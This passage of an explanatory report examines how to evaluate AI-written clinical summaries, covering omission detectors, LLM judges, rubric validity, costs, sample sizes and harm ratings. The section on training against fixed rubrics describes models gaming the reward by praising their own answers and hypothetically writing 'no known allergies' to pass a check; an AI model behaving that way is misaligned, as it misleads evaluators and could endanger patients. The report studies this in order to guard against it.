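Some of the undetected omissions may be harmless because the note states the fact elsewhere. But that statement was usually under a different heading, so a doctor who checked only the allergy section might not see an allergy mentioned in the patient's history. Even with these notes excluded, the pipeline would have caught only about 31% of omissions and the single call 44%.

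The pipeline also needs a separate check for commission errors, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any facts from it. Averaging the pipeline's verdicts gave a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered content, compared with 0.978 for the single call.

The pipeline may have had an advantage because it resembles the procedure that created the test. The researchers respond that a simpler method, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, did about as well on paired discrimination. The team also selected ten cases in which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, and a physician sided with the pipeline in all ten. But the physician was Fox, and nobody outside the team has checked whether the test's omissions match what doctors would consider failures.

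Results on real scribes' notes were less encouraging. The researchers ran three judges on 87 notes in which their audit had confirmed an omission and 174 in which it had found no errors.

| Judge | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 85.1% | 44.2% |

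Real notes often lack several facts, which makes them easier to flag. Some apparent false alarms may also be omissions that the audit missed or considered too minor to count. When the researchers flagged only notes that the single call scored below 8, they caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions, with 5.2% false alarms. A hospital would need its own set of carefully checked notes to choose a threshold, because the study's threshold wouldn't transfer.

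### When there is no source to list from

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether judges could tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient's medical question left out something the patient needed to know. The judges had no transcript or record to compare the answer with, so they had to rely on medical knowledge.

Three models each judged 540 answers that clinicians had reviewed for omissions and 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. The judges' AUROC for separating complete answers from incomplete ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

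A judge could also agree with a clinician's verdict for a different reason. When both considered an answer incomplete, the judge fully identified the clinician's concern only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician thought an answer about weightlifting during pregnancy should warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead faulted the answer for omitting warnings about when to stop exercising and about conditions that make lifting unsafe. A developer who added those warnings would have made the answer longer without addressing the clinician's concern.

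These results have limits. One of the three models, GPT-5 Mini, was a small version of GPT-5, and the other two were older. GPT-5 Mini also compared the judges' reasons, including its own, with the clinicians'. For HealthBench, a model decided which answers met the clinicians' criteria.

The study also shows that a checklist isn't enough by itself. For the 540 answers, the models wrote a checklist for each question, using criteria from two similar HealthBench questions as examples, but the AUROC was still only 0.50 or 0.51. In about 81% of the checklist method's false alarms across the study, the judge objected to gaps that the clinician considered non-essential. These checklists relied on model-generated criteria for a good answer, whereas Fox and colleagues could take their facts from a transcript.

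### Doctors miss omissions too

Unlike language model judges, human reviewers may not find omissions especially hard to catch. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same as for factual errors. The judges' weakness on omissions may therefore be a feature of current language models.

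But those physicians, who didn't have the source documents, still missed most of both kinds of error. In another study the team cites, clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions. The tasks differ too much to show whether doctors are better than the pipeline or the single call, but a hospital can't assume that a doctor who signs a note has noticed what is missing.

### A long list instead of a short one

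A broad check that lists the source's facts and checks each one resembles a long targeted check. MedFactEval's method checks three facts per patient, while the pipeline checks about 38. The broad check still has one advantage, because its list comes from the source and may include a fact that no expert thought to request. If the pneumonia patient's record mentioned an unusual reaction to a contrast dye, the pipeline could list it even if a doctor writing three key facts would not.

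The pipeline still depends on a judgment about importance. When the researchers also let it flag missing facts graded one level below critical, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. The grades are also open to dispute. Fox reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had flagged as critical and at first agreed with one of the grades. After looking at the context, Fox agreed with six.

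## Who writes the criteria and what a short list leaves out

MedFactEval's three facts and the pipeline's 38 depend on someone's view of what matters. If the doctor who lists the pneumonia patient's key facts forgets the allergy, a summary that omits it will pass, however carefully the judge checks. The evaluator therefore needs a sound way to choose criteria and a way to find what is missing from the list.

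### Starting from the decision

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described one way to begin in its nonbinding draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the *question of interest*, which is the question somebody has to answer, and the *context of use*, which covers what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the answer. It then rates the risk based on *model influence*, which is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how serious a wrong decision would be.

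In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs that choice, and the consequence of an error is high because a participant could have the reaction at home. The company therefore needs strong evidence that the model works.

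The same questions apply to hospital summaries, though the guidance isn't about them. For the pneumonia patient, the question of interest might be which drugs she can safely take after discharge. The context of use is a summary for a doctor who probably won't open the record. The summary's influence is therefore high, and so is the consequence of an error, because a severe allergic reaction can kill. If a pharmacist checked every prescription against the allergy field in the record, the summary would have less influence, and the hospital could reasonably be less strict about the allergy criterion.

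The evaluator still has to decide which facts to check. They can get ideas by comparing a sample of outputs with their sources to find errors the system has already made. The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, for example, would give a hospital reason to check allergies and medication. But a small sample will often miss rare errors. If one summary in 200 omits an allergy, a sample of 100 summaries has a 61% chance of containing none with that error.

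Experts can name dangers that haven't yet appeared in a sample, but the list depends on which experts are chosen. Senior hospital physicians chose MedFactEval's key facts, and only five of the 90 were follow-up actions. Family doctors, who often arrange the follow-up, might have chosen more. Patients may know of needs that neither group would list, such as being unable to swallow large tablets.

### Asking a panel what is essential

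Once there is a draft list, the evaluator can ask a panel which items are essential. The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure for this in 1975, and Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply it to rubrics for AI systems:

content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

If nine of ten doctors call the allergy essential, its ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. If two of ten call the X-ray date essential, its ratio is −0.6, and the evaluator can probably drop it.

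This vote can remove bad criteria but can't reveal missing ones, because the panel only sees what is on the list. When Aich and colleagues deleted about half the criteria from each of 60 expert-written rubrics, the average ratio held steady because the remaining criteria were as essential as before. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking panel members to write their own lists before they see the draft. The same study includes a similar step, in which each panel member proposes objectives for the task and then rates how well the criteria cover them.

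The panel in that study was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists per task, such as an interventional cardiologist and a cardiac paramedic. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that the researchers could score, the panel tended to consider the most heavily weighted criteria less essential. The researchers conclude that the human experts who wrote these rubrics weighted them backwards, but GPT-5.5 may have misjudged what mattered.

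### Criteria that change during grading

People often can't state all their criteria before they have seen some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had nine practitioners try EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and then looks for automatic checks that match the user's own grades. The practitioners needed criteria to start grading, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce.

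Adding criteria usually improves the list, but reinterpreting existing ones is riskier, because a doctor who reads 50 summaries that don't mention allergies may start to see the omission as normal. An evaluator can reduce this risk by revising the criteria on one batch of outputs, regrading that batch under the final wording, and reporting results from a fresh batch.

Researchers have since tried to learn criteria from experts' existing comments. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads reviewers' comments on drafts and writes a rubric to explain them. It then uses the rubric to predict what a reviewer would say about particular passages, compares its predictions with the real comments, and revises the criteria that led to wrong predictions. After up to ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that predicts best on a separate set of drafts.

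For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. The first version covered problems such as missing citations and vague research questions. The second added criteria for misplaced content and for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, both of which the reviewer had evidently cared about.

Across nine tasks, the average prediction score rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with the final rubric. Only two tasks used real reviewers' comments, and their gains were small, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. For the other seven, language models had written the drafts and the researchers had derived the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a rubric to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro both learned the rubrics and scored the predictions, which could have biased the scores towards its own reading of the comments.

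A hospital could apply the same method to the corrections doctors make to AI drafts. But the resulting rubric would cover only what those doctors had noticed, and physicians miss many omissions. The rubric for research proposals describes one person's standards, because all the comments came from one reviewer.

### Whether graders agree on importance

Without a written standard, graders may disagree widely about how much a missing fact matters. In the study by Fox and colleagues, language models agreed much more when they used a written rubric (kappa 0.66) than when they did not (0.18), although the comparison also involved different models and details.

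Models also graded details as more serious when they used the rubric. For one model family, kappa between the grades with and without the rubric was 0.39. Some of that disagreement is presumably noise, since the grades without a rubric were unstable, but the shift towards severity shows that the people who wrote the rubric set a stricter standard than the models would have used.

Clinicians can apply the rubric fairly consistently. A clinician with no other involvement in the study graded 12 findings from the scribe audit and matched the existing grade on nine. A physician on the research team matched 16 of 20. Neither was ever more than one grade away. But when a method flags a note only if a critical fact is missing, a difference of one grade can determine whether an omission is flagged.

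These results show that different people can use the rubric in much the same way. The clinicians were applying its definitions, so the results don't show whether it puts the right facts in the top grade.

### Agreement under a shared rubric

Suppose a hospital has two doctors grade the pneumonia patient's summary with a rubric that covers only the diagnosis and the blood thinner. Both give the summary full marks, but neither has checked for the allergy. Measurement researchers would call this rubric *reliable*, because the graders reproduce each other's scores, but not *valid*, because those scores don't reflect what the rubric is supposed to measure.

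*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested how far agreement between LLM judges depends on sharing a rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored two models' answers to 100 writing tasks. In one arrangement, each judge wrote its own rubric for every task. In another, all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria under them. In a third, Claude wrote the whole rubric and the other judges used it. The table gives the correlation between judges' scores.

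| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's answers | Qwen3-235B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Five headings | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A whole rubric | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Averaged over the two models, the correlation rose from about 0.24 to 0.62 when the judges shared only the rubric's headings. Sharing the rest of the rubric made little further difference. Song and colleagues conclude that a rubric's structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement between judges.

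That share may be too high. The paper also reports average correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for what appears to be the same arrangement as the table's first row. With those figures as the starting point, the headings would account for less than a quarter of the agreement. The tasks were also open-ended writing, for which many standards are reasonable. Rubrics for a discharge summary would probably overlap more, because any judge might list the diagnosis and the medication.

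In one of the study's examples, the judges agreed on a wrong verdict. They gave more than nine out of ten to a model-written investor pitch for an after-school tutoring company in China, praising its formatting and confident projections. None mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the researchers made each judge write down relevant background knowledge before drawing up a rubric, Claude lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini stayed at 9.9. Agreement fell because two of the judges had identified a serious problem.

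An evaluator who relied on agreement alone to accept or reject the judges would have kept the version that missed the ban. Lower agreement doesn't generally indicate better judgment, though, and the study had no human scores to show which method was more accurate. Comparing some of the judges' verdicts with known facts, or with the outcome of a decision test, would give better evidence of whether the rubric is right.

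### Criteria written by a model

Writing criteria for each case takes a lot of expert time, so developers increasingly have language models do it. The usual test of a model-written rubric is whether it resembles an expert's or gives similar scores. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether improving an answer's score on the model's rubric also improves its score on the expert's.

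They took 105 questions from HealthBench, along with the rubrics that physicians had written for them. Three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5) each wrote their own rubric after seeing only the question. The researchers then had GPT-5.6-Terra answer each question and revise its answer, changing as little as possible, until it met every criterion in the generated rubric. They scored the revised answer on the physicians' rubric:

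improvement carried over = net gain in expert criteria met / expert criteria failed at first

Only the Opus-5 rubrics produced a statistically significant gain, of 11%, so answers that met all of Opus-5's criteria still failed most of the expert criteria they had failed before. When the researchers changed one criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the generated criteria that an answer had initially failed did not change the score on the expert rubric.

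The generated rubrics did better at detecting large drops in quality. When GPT-5.6-Terra rewrote its answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. In the opposite test, answers rewritten to fail the expert rubric also failed 40% to 65% of the generated criteria they had met. A hospital could use a generated rubric to notice that a software update has made its summaries much worse, but it shouldn't expect the rubric to identify what a good doctor would add. Because the test made answers fail every criterion, it doesn't show that these rubrics would detect a smaller error, such as a single missing allergy.

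The usual measures of similarity to the expert rubrics didn't show this difference, and they also depended on how the researchers defined a match. A score for overlapping criteria was about 0.5 under one definition and as low as 0.1 under a stricter one.

The rubric-writing models might have done better with an example of a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained on generated rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench questions when the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't. Training on physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%. The result supports methods such as DeCE, which derive criteria from an expert's answer, though an expert still has to write that answer.

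An alternative that takes less work is to reuse criteria. HealthBench contains about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. According to Skalnes and colleagues, a project called Health-SCORE grouped criteria like these into a shared set of 29. An evaluator could check a new answer against those 29 without writing new ones.

Shared criteria necessarily lose some detail. A criterion written for one patient might require the right paracetamol dose for someone who weighs 50 kg. A shared version could require correct dosing, but the judge would have to work out the dose itself. Health-SCORE tested its shared criteria by training models on them and measuring the quality of the answers. This shows whether the criteria are useful for training, but not whether they catch the same failures as the originals. An evaluator with a fixed budget could use shared criteria for ordinary matters and have experts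 write only the criteria that depend on the patient, such as one about the penicillin allergy.

### When readers disagree about what matters

Doctors may argue about whether the summary needs the X-ray date, but most would agree that it needs the allergy. In other settings, people with a stake in an output may disagree even about which points are most important. When a government asks the public about a policy and a model summarises the replies, participants can reasonably expect the summary to reflect their views. No expert has an obvious right to decide that some of those views are unimportant.

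*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) deals with summaries of this kind. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question and rated a summary of other people's opinions. One of their four ratings was for representativeness, meaning how well the summary captured the opinion they had just written. This rating didn't depend on a list of important views drawn up beforehand.

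To find out whether summaries neglect minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on US tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They defined minority views in two ways, first as the opinions of people who thought they differed from most Americans on the topic, and second as opinions that a program identified as unlike the rest.

Both groups tended to score lower for representativeness, on a scale from 0 to 1. For people who considered themselves a minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the unusual opinions, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap.

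The two minorities had few members in common. On each question, less than 10% of the opinions that fell into either group fell into both. One person who felt in the minority said only that it was too early to judge the tariffs. Someone else made the unusual argument that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority. A criterion such as "includes minority views" could therefore refer to either group, and a summary might include one group's views while neglecting the other's.

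The gaps are uncertain. The scores came from a small model that the researchers had trained on 3,600 of the 4,500 judgments. On the other 900, its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, though this was much better than the best general-purpose LLM judge, which reached about 0.20. If the trained model tends to give low scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions, some of the gap could come from the model and not from the summaries.

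An overall average would hide the problem even if the judge were perfect. If 10% of participants score 0.08 lower than everyone else, the average falls by only 0.008. An evaluator who cares about these participants has to report their scores separately, which means deciding in advance who they are. It would make sense to ask participants how to define this group, and to use more than one definition.

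### Training against a fixed list

A developer can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. The model writes several answers to the same question, an LLM judge scores each one against the rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, this rewards anything that raises the score, whether or not it helps the reader.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with fixed rubrics. The first is that models can learn to praise their own answers. In earlier work by other researchers, models did this by, for example, announcing that the advice below was the most relevant, and LLM judges often accepted these claims. The second is that fixed rubrics ignore qualities that nobody listed. Suppose the only criterion for a chemistry answer is that it mentions limewater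 turning milky, which is a test for carbon dioxide. An answer that meets this criterion gets full marks whether it also adds something useful or an irrelevant fact, so the model has no reason to prefer the useful addition.

The researchers express the problem mathematically. They assume that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, only some of which are in the rubric:

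true value = points on listed criteria + points on unlisted criteria

Training uses only the first part. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the resulting error in each training step is at most the total weight of the unlisted criteria times a constant that depends on the model. The earlier rubric for the invented summary gives one point each to the diagnosis and the blood thinner and three to the allergy, so this limit is three times as high when the allergy is left out as when the blood thinner is. The actual error may be much smaller.

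Their remedy is to add criteria during training. At each step, the current model and an earlier version answer the same question. Another language model compares pairs of answers, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the researchers typically added about eight new criteria per question. In tests with a small model, this improved results by up to 8% compared with a fixed rubric.

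Comparing answers should work well against bad habits such as self-praise, because the habit will appear in the newer answer and not in the older one. It is less likely to reveal something that both answers leave out. The instructions require every new criterion to come from one of the two answers, so if neither mentions the patient's allergy, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion about it. A developer would have to get that criterion from the patient's record or a doctor.

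A model might also learn less from a short list than from a long one. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained only on criteria labelled essential scored 34.9% on HealthBench questions, against 37.2% for one trained on all the criteria. This is weak evidence, because removing the importance labels raised the score by almost as much, to 38.8%. HealthBench also rewards many minor qualities, which favours a model trained on a long list. The same study found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than criteria written for each question.

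If a developer trains a model on the hospital's criteria, a high score on them can become nearly meaningless. For example, if the list requires every summary to state the patient's allergies, a model could learn to write "no known allergies" whenever it doesn't find one quickly. The summary would pass that criterion unless the judge also checked the statement against the record. The hospital can guard against this by withholding some of its criteria and test cases from the developer, and by checking every claim in a sample of summaries for errors the list doesn't mention.

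## What the scores cost and what they tell a reader

A hospital that wants to check a list of critical facts in every summary, and every claim in a sample of them, has to pay for both. Part of the cost is fixed, because someone has to write the criteria and test whether the judges apply them correctly. The rest grows with the number of outputs:

total cost = fixed cost + outputs × (expert time per case + checks × judges × cost per verdict)

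A verdict is one judge's answer to one check, such as whether a summary mentions a penicillin allergy.

### Where the money goes

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 summaries to evaluate. Checking three key facts in each with ten LLM judges, as MedFactEval does, takes 1,000 × 3 × 10 = 30,000 verdicts. (MedFactEval also checks for contradictions, which would double this number.) Checking 40 claims in each with one judge takes 40,000. The totals are similar, but only choosing key facts requires an expert to look at every case. If a doctor takes five minutes to choose three facts, the hospital needs about 83 hours of doctors' time before the judging can start.

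The verdicts themselves are cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Autorubric* that they paid $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on long AI-written research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 4 cents per verdict and Gemini 3 Flash about 0.7 cents. The same Gemini model cost about 0.06 cents per verdict on students' chemistry answers of about 120 words, so the length of the text can affect the price as much as the choice of judge. At these prices, from early 2026, 40,000 verdicts would cost between $25 and $1,600. Claim-by-claim checking costs more because models also have to split each summary into claims and search the record. But even at $20 an hour, 83 hours of a doctor's time would cost more than $1,600.

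Verdicts from clinicians cost far more. The almost 40,000 that went into testing VeriFact took 1,618 hours.

Testing the judges also takes experts' time, though not for every case. Grolleau and colleagues needed 1,260 judgments from physicians to validate MedFactEval's jury. A hospital would have to repeat some of this work if it changed the judges or the type of document.

### Criteria that can be reused

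Experts write reusable criteria once, so their hours don't grow with the number of outputs judged. Suppose a panel spends 100 hours writing and testing one checklist for all discharge summaries, with items such as "lists every drug allergy in the record". For 1,000 summaries, this takes longer than the 83 hours needed to choose facts case by case. For 10,000 summaries, the checklist still takes 100 hours, compared with 833. The two methods take the same time at 1,200 summaries. The checklist makes the judges' job harder, because they must find the patient's allergies in the record instead of checking the summary for one that a doctor has named.

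A long checklist also requires many verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google Research, built a checklist called RubricsTree to evaluate a health assistant's answers. A physician and eight health researchers and engineers reviewed about 4,000 real questions and produced a shared set of over 100 yes-or-no checks, far fewer than HealthBench's roughly 48,000 criteria. But applying 100 checks to 1,000 answers would still take 100,000 verdicts, many on points irrelevant to the question asked.

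RubricsTree groups its checks under broad headings, and a language model skips a whole group if the heading doesn't apply. Choosing the relevant checks this way took 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 64.2 seconds when a model considered every check separately. It also matched experts' choices 80.6% of the time, compared with 76.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may skip rare checks that matter for safety. A hospital could avoid that risk by always running its few most critical checks.

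Key facts can also be reused, as long as the patients stay the same. A hospital comparing ten versions of a system on 100 patients would have 1,000 summaries to judge, but its doctors would need to choose key facts for only 100 patients.

### Cheaper judges and the cost of their flags

The hospital could also use fewer judges. Grolleau and colleagues tried a jury of three models, Claude 3.5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1, which would need 9,000 verdicts in the example instead of 30,000. This smaller jury was cheaper and faster than the full one and met the study's standard for agreement with physicians. The cost may not fall by exactly 70%, because some models cost more to use than others.

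Fox and colleagues tested two omission detectors, a single call and a pipeline. The single call cost roughly a tenth as much per note as the pipeline. If several notes come from the same consultation, the pipeline can reuse its list of facts, and the single call then costs about a third as much.

That comparison leaves out the time doctors spend responding to flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 notes, the pipeline flagged 60 and the single call 108. Because the pipeline names the missing fact, a doctor might settle each of its flags in two minutes, or all 60 in two hours. After a flag from the single call, the doctor has to review the whole note. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) describes a study that gave doctors in training 10 minutes to review a patient's record and three to edit the summary. At 13 minutes each,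 the single call's 108 flags would take about 23 hours.

The single call would also find 18 more omissions, at a little over an hour of extra work for each. That could be worth the time if the missing facts are allergies, but probably not if they are minor details.

### What 300 clean summaries can show

Checking a sample costs less than checking everything, but the size of the sample limits what the hospital can conclude. If a share p of all summaries would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. That gives a simple rule:

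if none of n outputs fails, the failure rate is below about 3/n

A sample of 300 clean summaries supports a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean summaries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. To claim "under 0.1%", the hospital would need about 3,000 clean summaries. A perfect result on 30 patients, the number in MedFactEval's test, would support only "under 10%". A single failure among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

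The limit can be much weaker for a particular group of patients. If 10% of patients have a drug allergy, about 30 of the 300 summaries will be theirs. Even if all 30 have no failures, the failure rate for that group could be almost 10%.

The rule also assumes that the check catches every failure. In its test, the single call caught 36.9% of the notes that had an omission. If it checked 300 notes and a doctor found that every flag was a false alarm, the hospital could claim an omission rate under about 2.7%, not 1%. For the pipeline, which caught 24.6%, the limit would be about 4%. These figures also assume that the hospital's omissions are as easy to find as the ones in the study.

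### How false alarms add up

False alarms accumulate with every added check, as they do with must-pass criteria. If each check wrongly flags 3% of sound summaries and the mistakes are independent:

share of sound summaries flagged = 1 − 0.97^(number of checks)

Three checks would flag about 9% of sound summaries, and thirty would flag about 60%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 sound summaries if each review takes 13 minutes.

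| Checks per summary | Sound summaries flagged | Time spent reviewing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6.5 hours |
| 3 | 87 | 19 hours |
| 30 | 599 | 130 hours |

Stanford University (2026) estimates that writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, so a 13-minute review could use up much of the time an AI draft saves.

The checks' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Several checks might wrongly flag the same oddly worded summary, in which case fewer summaries would be flagged in total. If all thirty checks wrongly flagged the same summaries, together they would flag only 3%. The hospital can measure the combined rate by running all the checks on summaries that doctors have already verified.

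A majority vote can reduce false alarms. If three independent judges are each wrong 3% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, and thirty checks would flag about 8% of sound summaries, compared with 60% with a single judge. But judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels of judges on 80 chatbot conversations. Asking Gemini 3 Flash three or five times raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and asking GPT-5.4-nano repeatedly lowered its accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

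A panel of three different models also scored lower than Gemini alone, 57.1% against 60.4%. One member, the small Llama 3.1 8B, had agreed with the correct labels no better than chance. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. But MedFactEval's full jury did considerably better than any of its members. A hospital should therefore test each judge before adding it to a panel.

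### Agreement on the most important criteria

If missing one critical criterion can fail a summary, the hospital needs to know how reliable that verdict is. Rao and Callison-Burch developed Autorubric, an open-source tool for scoring outputs with rubrics, and used it to compare two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges scored three AI systems' answers about AI research against 931 criteria from an existing benchmark. Researchers had given each criterion a weight from 1 to 3.

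| Weight | Pairs of verdicts | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least on optional details, but they agreed no better on core findings than on supporting points. They gave different verdicts on about one core criterion in five. In 75% of all disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude didn't, so a hospital that switched from Gemini to Claude might see more failures even if its summaries hadn't changed. No human graded these answers, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was right. When one judge reports a critical failure, a person should confirm it before rejecting the summary.

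Zhang and colleagues found that RubricsTree agreed with human experts more closely than an earlier method that scores answers on broad principles. Its kappa with the experts was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for the earlier method. Its intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores match and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.876, compared with 0.291.

These are large gains, but the RubricsTree team ran the comparison itself, and at least one of its members had worked on the earlier method. The expert panel had one physician and five other health experts, and it was only "mostly" separate from the panel that wrote the checks. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the users' questions are private. The experts also appear to have judged the same specific checks as the model, so, as with MedFactEval, high agreement doesn't validate the choice of checks.

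### What an average hides

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether scores fell when something went wrong. In one test, they withheld users' health data from the assistant, as might happen if a connection to a fitness tracker failed. Under the earlier method, the assistant's average score rose by 12% to 15%, depending on the type of question. A manager who saw only that score would have mistaken a broken data feed for an improvement. RubricsTree's scores fell by 8% to 27%.

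An average can also hide a weakness that a strength offsets. In the study that Subramanian and Rosner discuss, AI-written and physician-written summaries had similar overall quality, but the AI's were more complete and contained more invented statements, some of which remained after doctors edited the summaries. A hospital that knew only the overall score wouldn't know to warn its staff about the invented statements.

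### Counting errors and rating harm

The same summaries can look much better or worse depending on whether an evaluator counts errors or rates their severity. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians recorded errors and rated potential harm from 0 to 7, without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written each summary. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* describes a similar scale, on which 1 means distress or inconvenience, 4 means permanent harm and 7 means death.

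| Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm rating per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Individual errors rated 4 or higher | 6 | 5 |
| Average harm rating per summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Summaries rated 4 or higher | 1 | 0 |

A critic and a supporter of the AI could each quote an accurate figure from this study. The AI made 60% more errors, and although its errors were individually no more harmful, the average harm rating for its summaries was more than twice as high. But both averages were below 1, and reviewers rated the two groups similarly for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5).

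The number of serious failures also depends on whether reviewers rate individual errors or whole summaries. Six of the AI's errors were rated 4 or higher, but only one of its summaries was. If one serious error were enough to fail a summary, up to six AI summaries and five phys
icians' summaries would fail. If the overall ratings were used instead, one AI summary and no physicians' summaries would fail. With only 100 summaries in each group, that last difference could easily be due to chance.

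An average harm rating should be reported with a count of serious cases. The AI's average of 0.84 could also have come from 12 potentially fatal summaries and 88 harmless ones. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records*, a study of patients with acute poisoning, average harm was low for every group of records. But reviewers rated eight of DeepSeek's 256 records at 4 or higher, compared with five of ChatGPT's and two of the physicians'. The study reports this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.02), although a standard chi-squared test on these counts gives about 0.16. The researchers may have used a different test, but the counts alone are weak evidence that the models' records were more dangerous than the physicians'.

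In May 2026, *JAMA Network Open* published a pilot of MedAgentBrief, the summary-writing method from the MedFactEval study, on a hospital ward. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They found missing information in 25, factual mistakes in 20 and invented content in two. They thought that 88 drafts had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. The number of failures therefore depends heavily on the rule:

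| A draft fails if it has... | Failures among 100 drafts |
|---|---|
| Any reported error | 25 to 47, depending on how many had more than one kind |
| Any potential for harm | 12 |
| Potential for moderate harm or worse | 1 |

The physicians had used 88 of these 100 drafts in their final summaries. They gave feedback on only 12 of the 165 drafts they hadn't used, so the worst drafts may be missing from the results. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because the 100 drafts weren't a random sample. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed. The Stanford researchers were also testing their own tool.

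Severity ratings can be disputed too. According to Stanford University, the draft rated as having potential for moderate harm left out a completed course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers judged that the omission posed no risk.

### What a named failure tells doctors and managers

A doctor who reads "penicillin allergy missing" can check the allergy field in the record, whereas a score of 92% gives nothing specific to check. But the named fact has to be the right one. Fox and colleagues tested this on real notes in which their audit had confirmed an omission. The pipeline named the same missing fact as the audit in three quarters of those it flagged.

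Managers need to know why failures happen, because they can't tell from an omission rate of 25% what to change. In the Stanford pilot, Epocrates reports, many omissions involved events after the system had written its overnight draft. Others involved laboratory or pathology results stored outside the clinical notes, or details the model hadn't treated as important. The hospital could deal with late events by generating the draft closer to discharge, and with missing results by giving the model access to them. Changing the prompt might help with the overlooked details, but not with information the model never received.

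### When one number is enough

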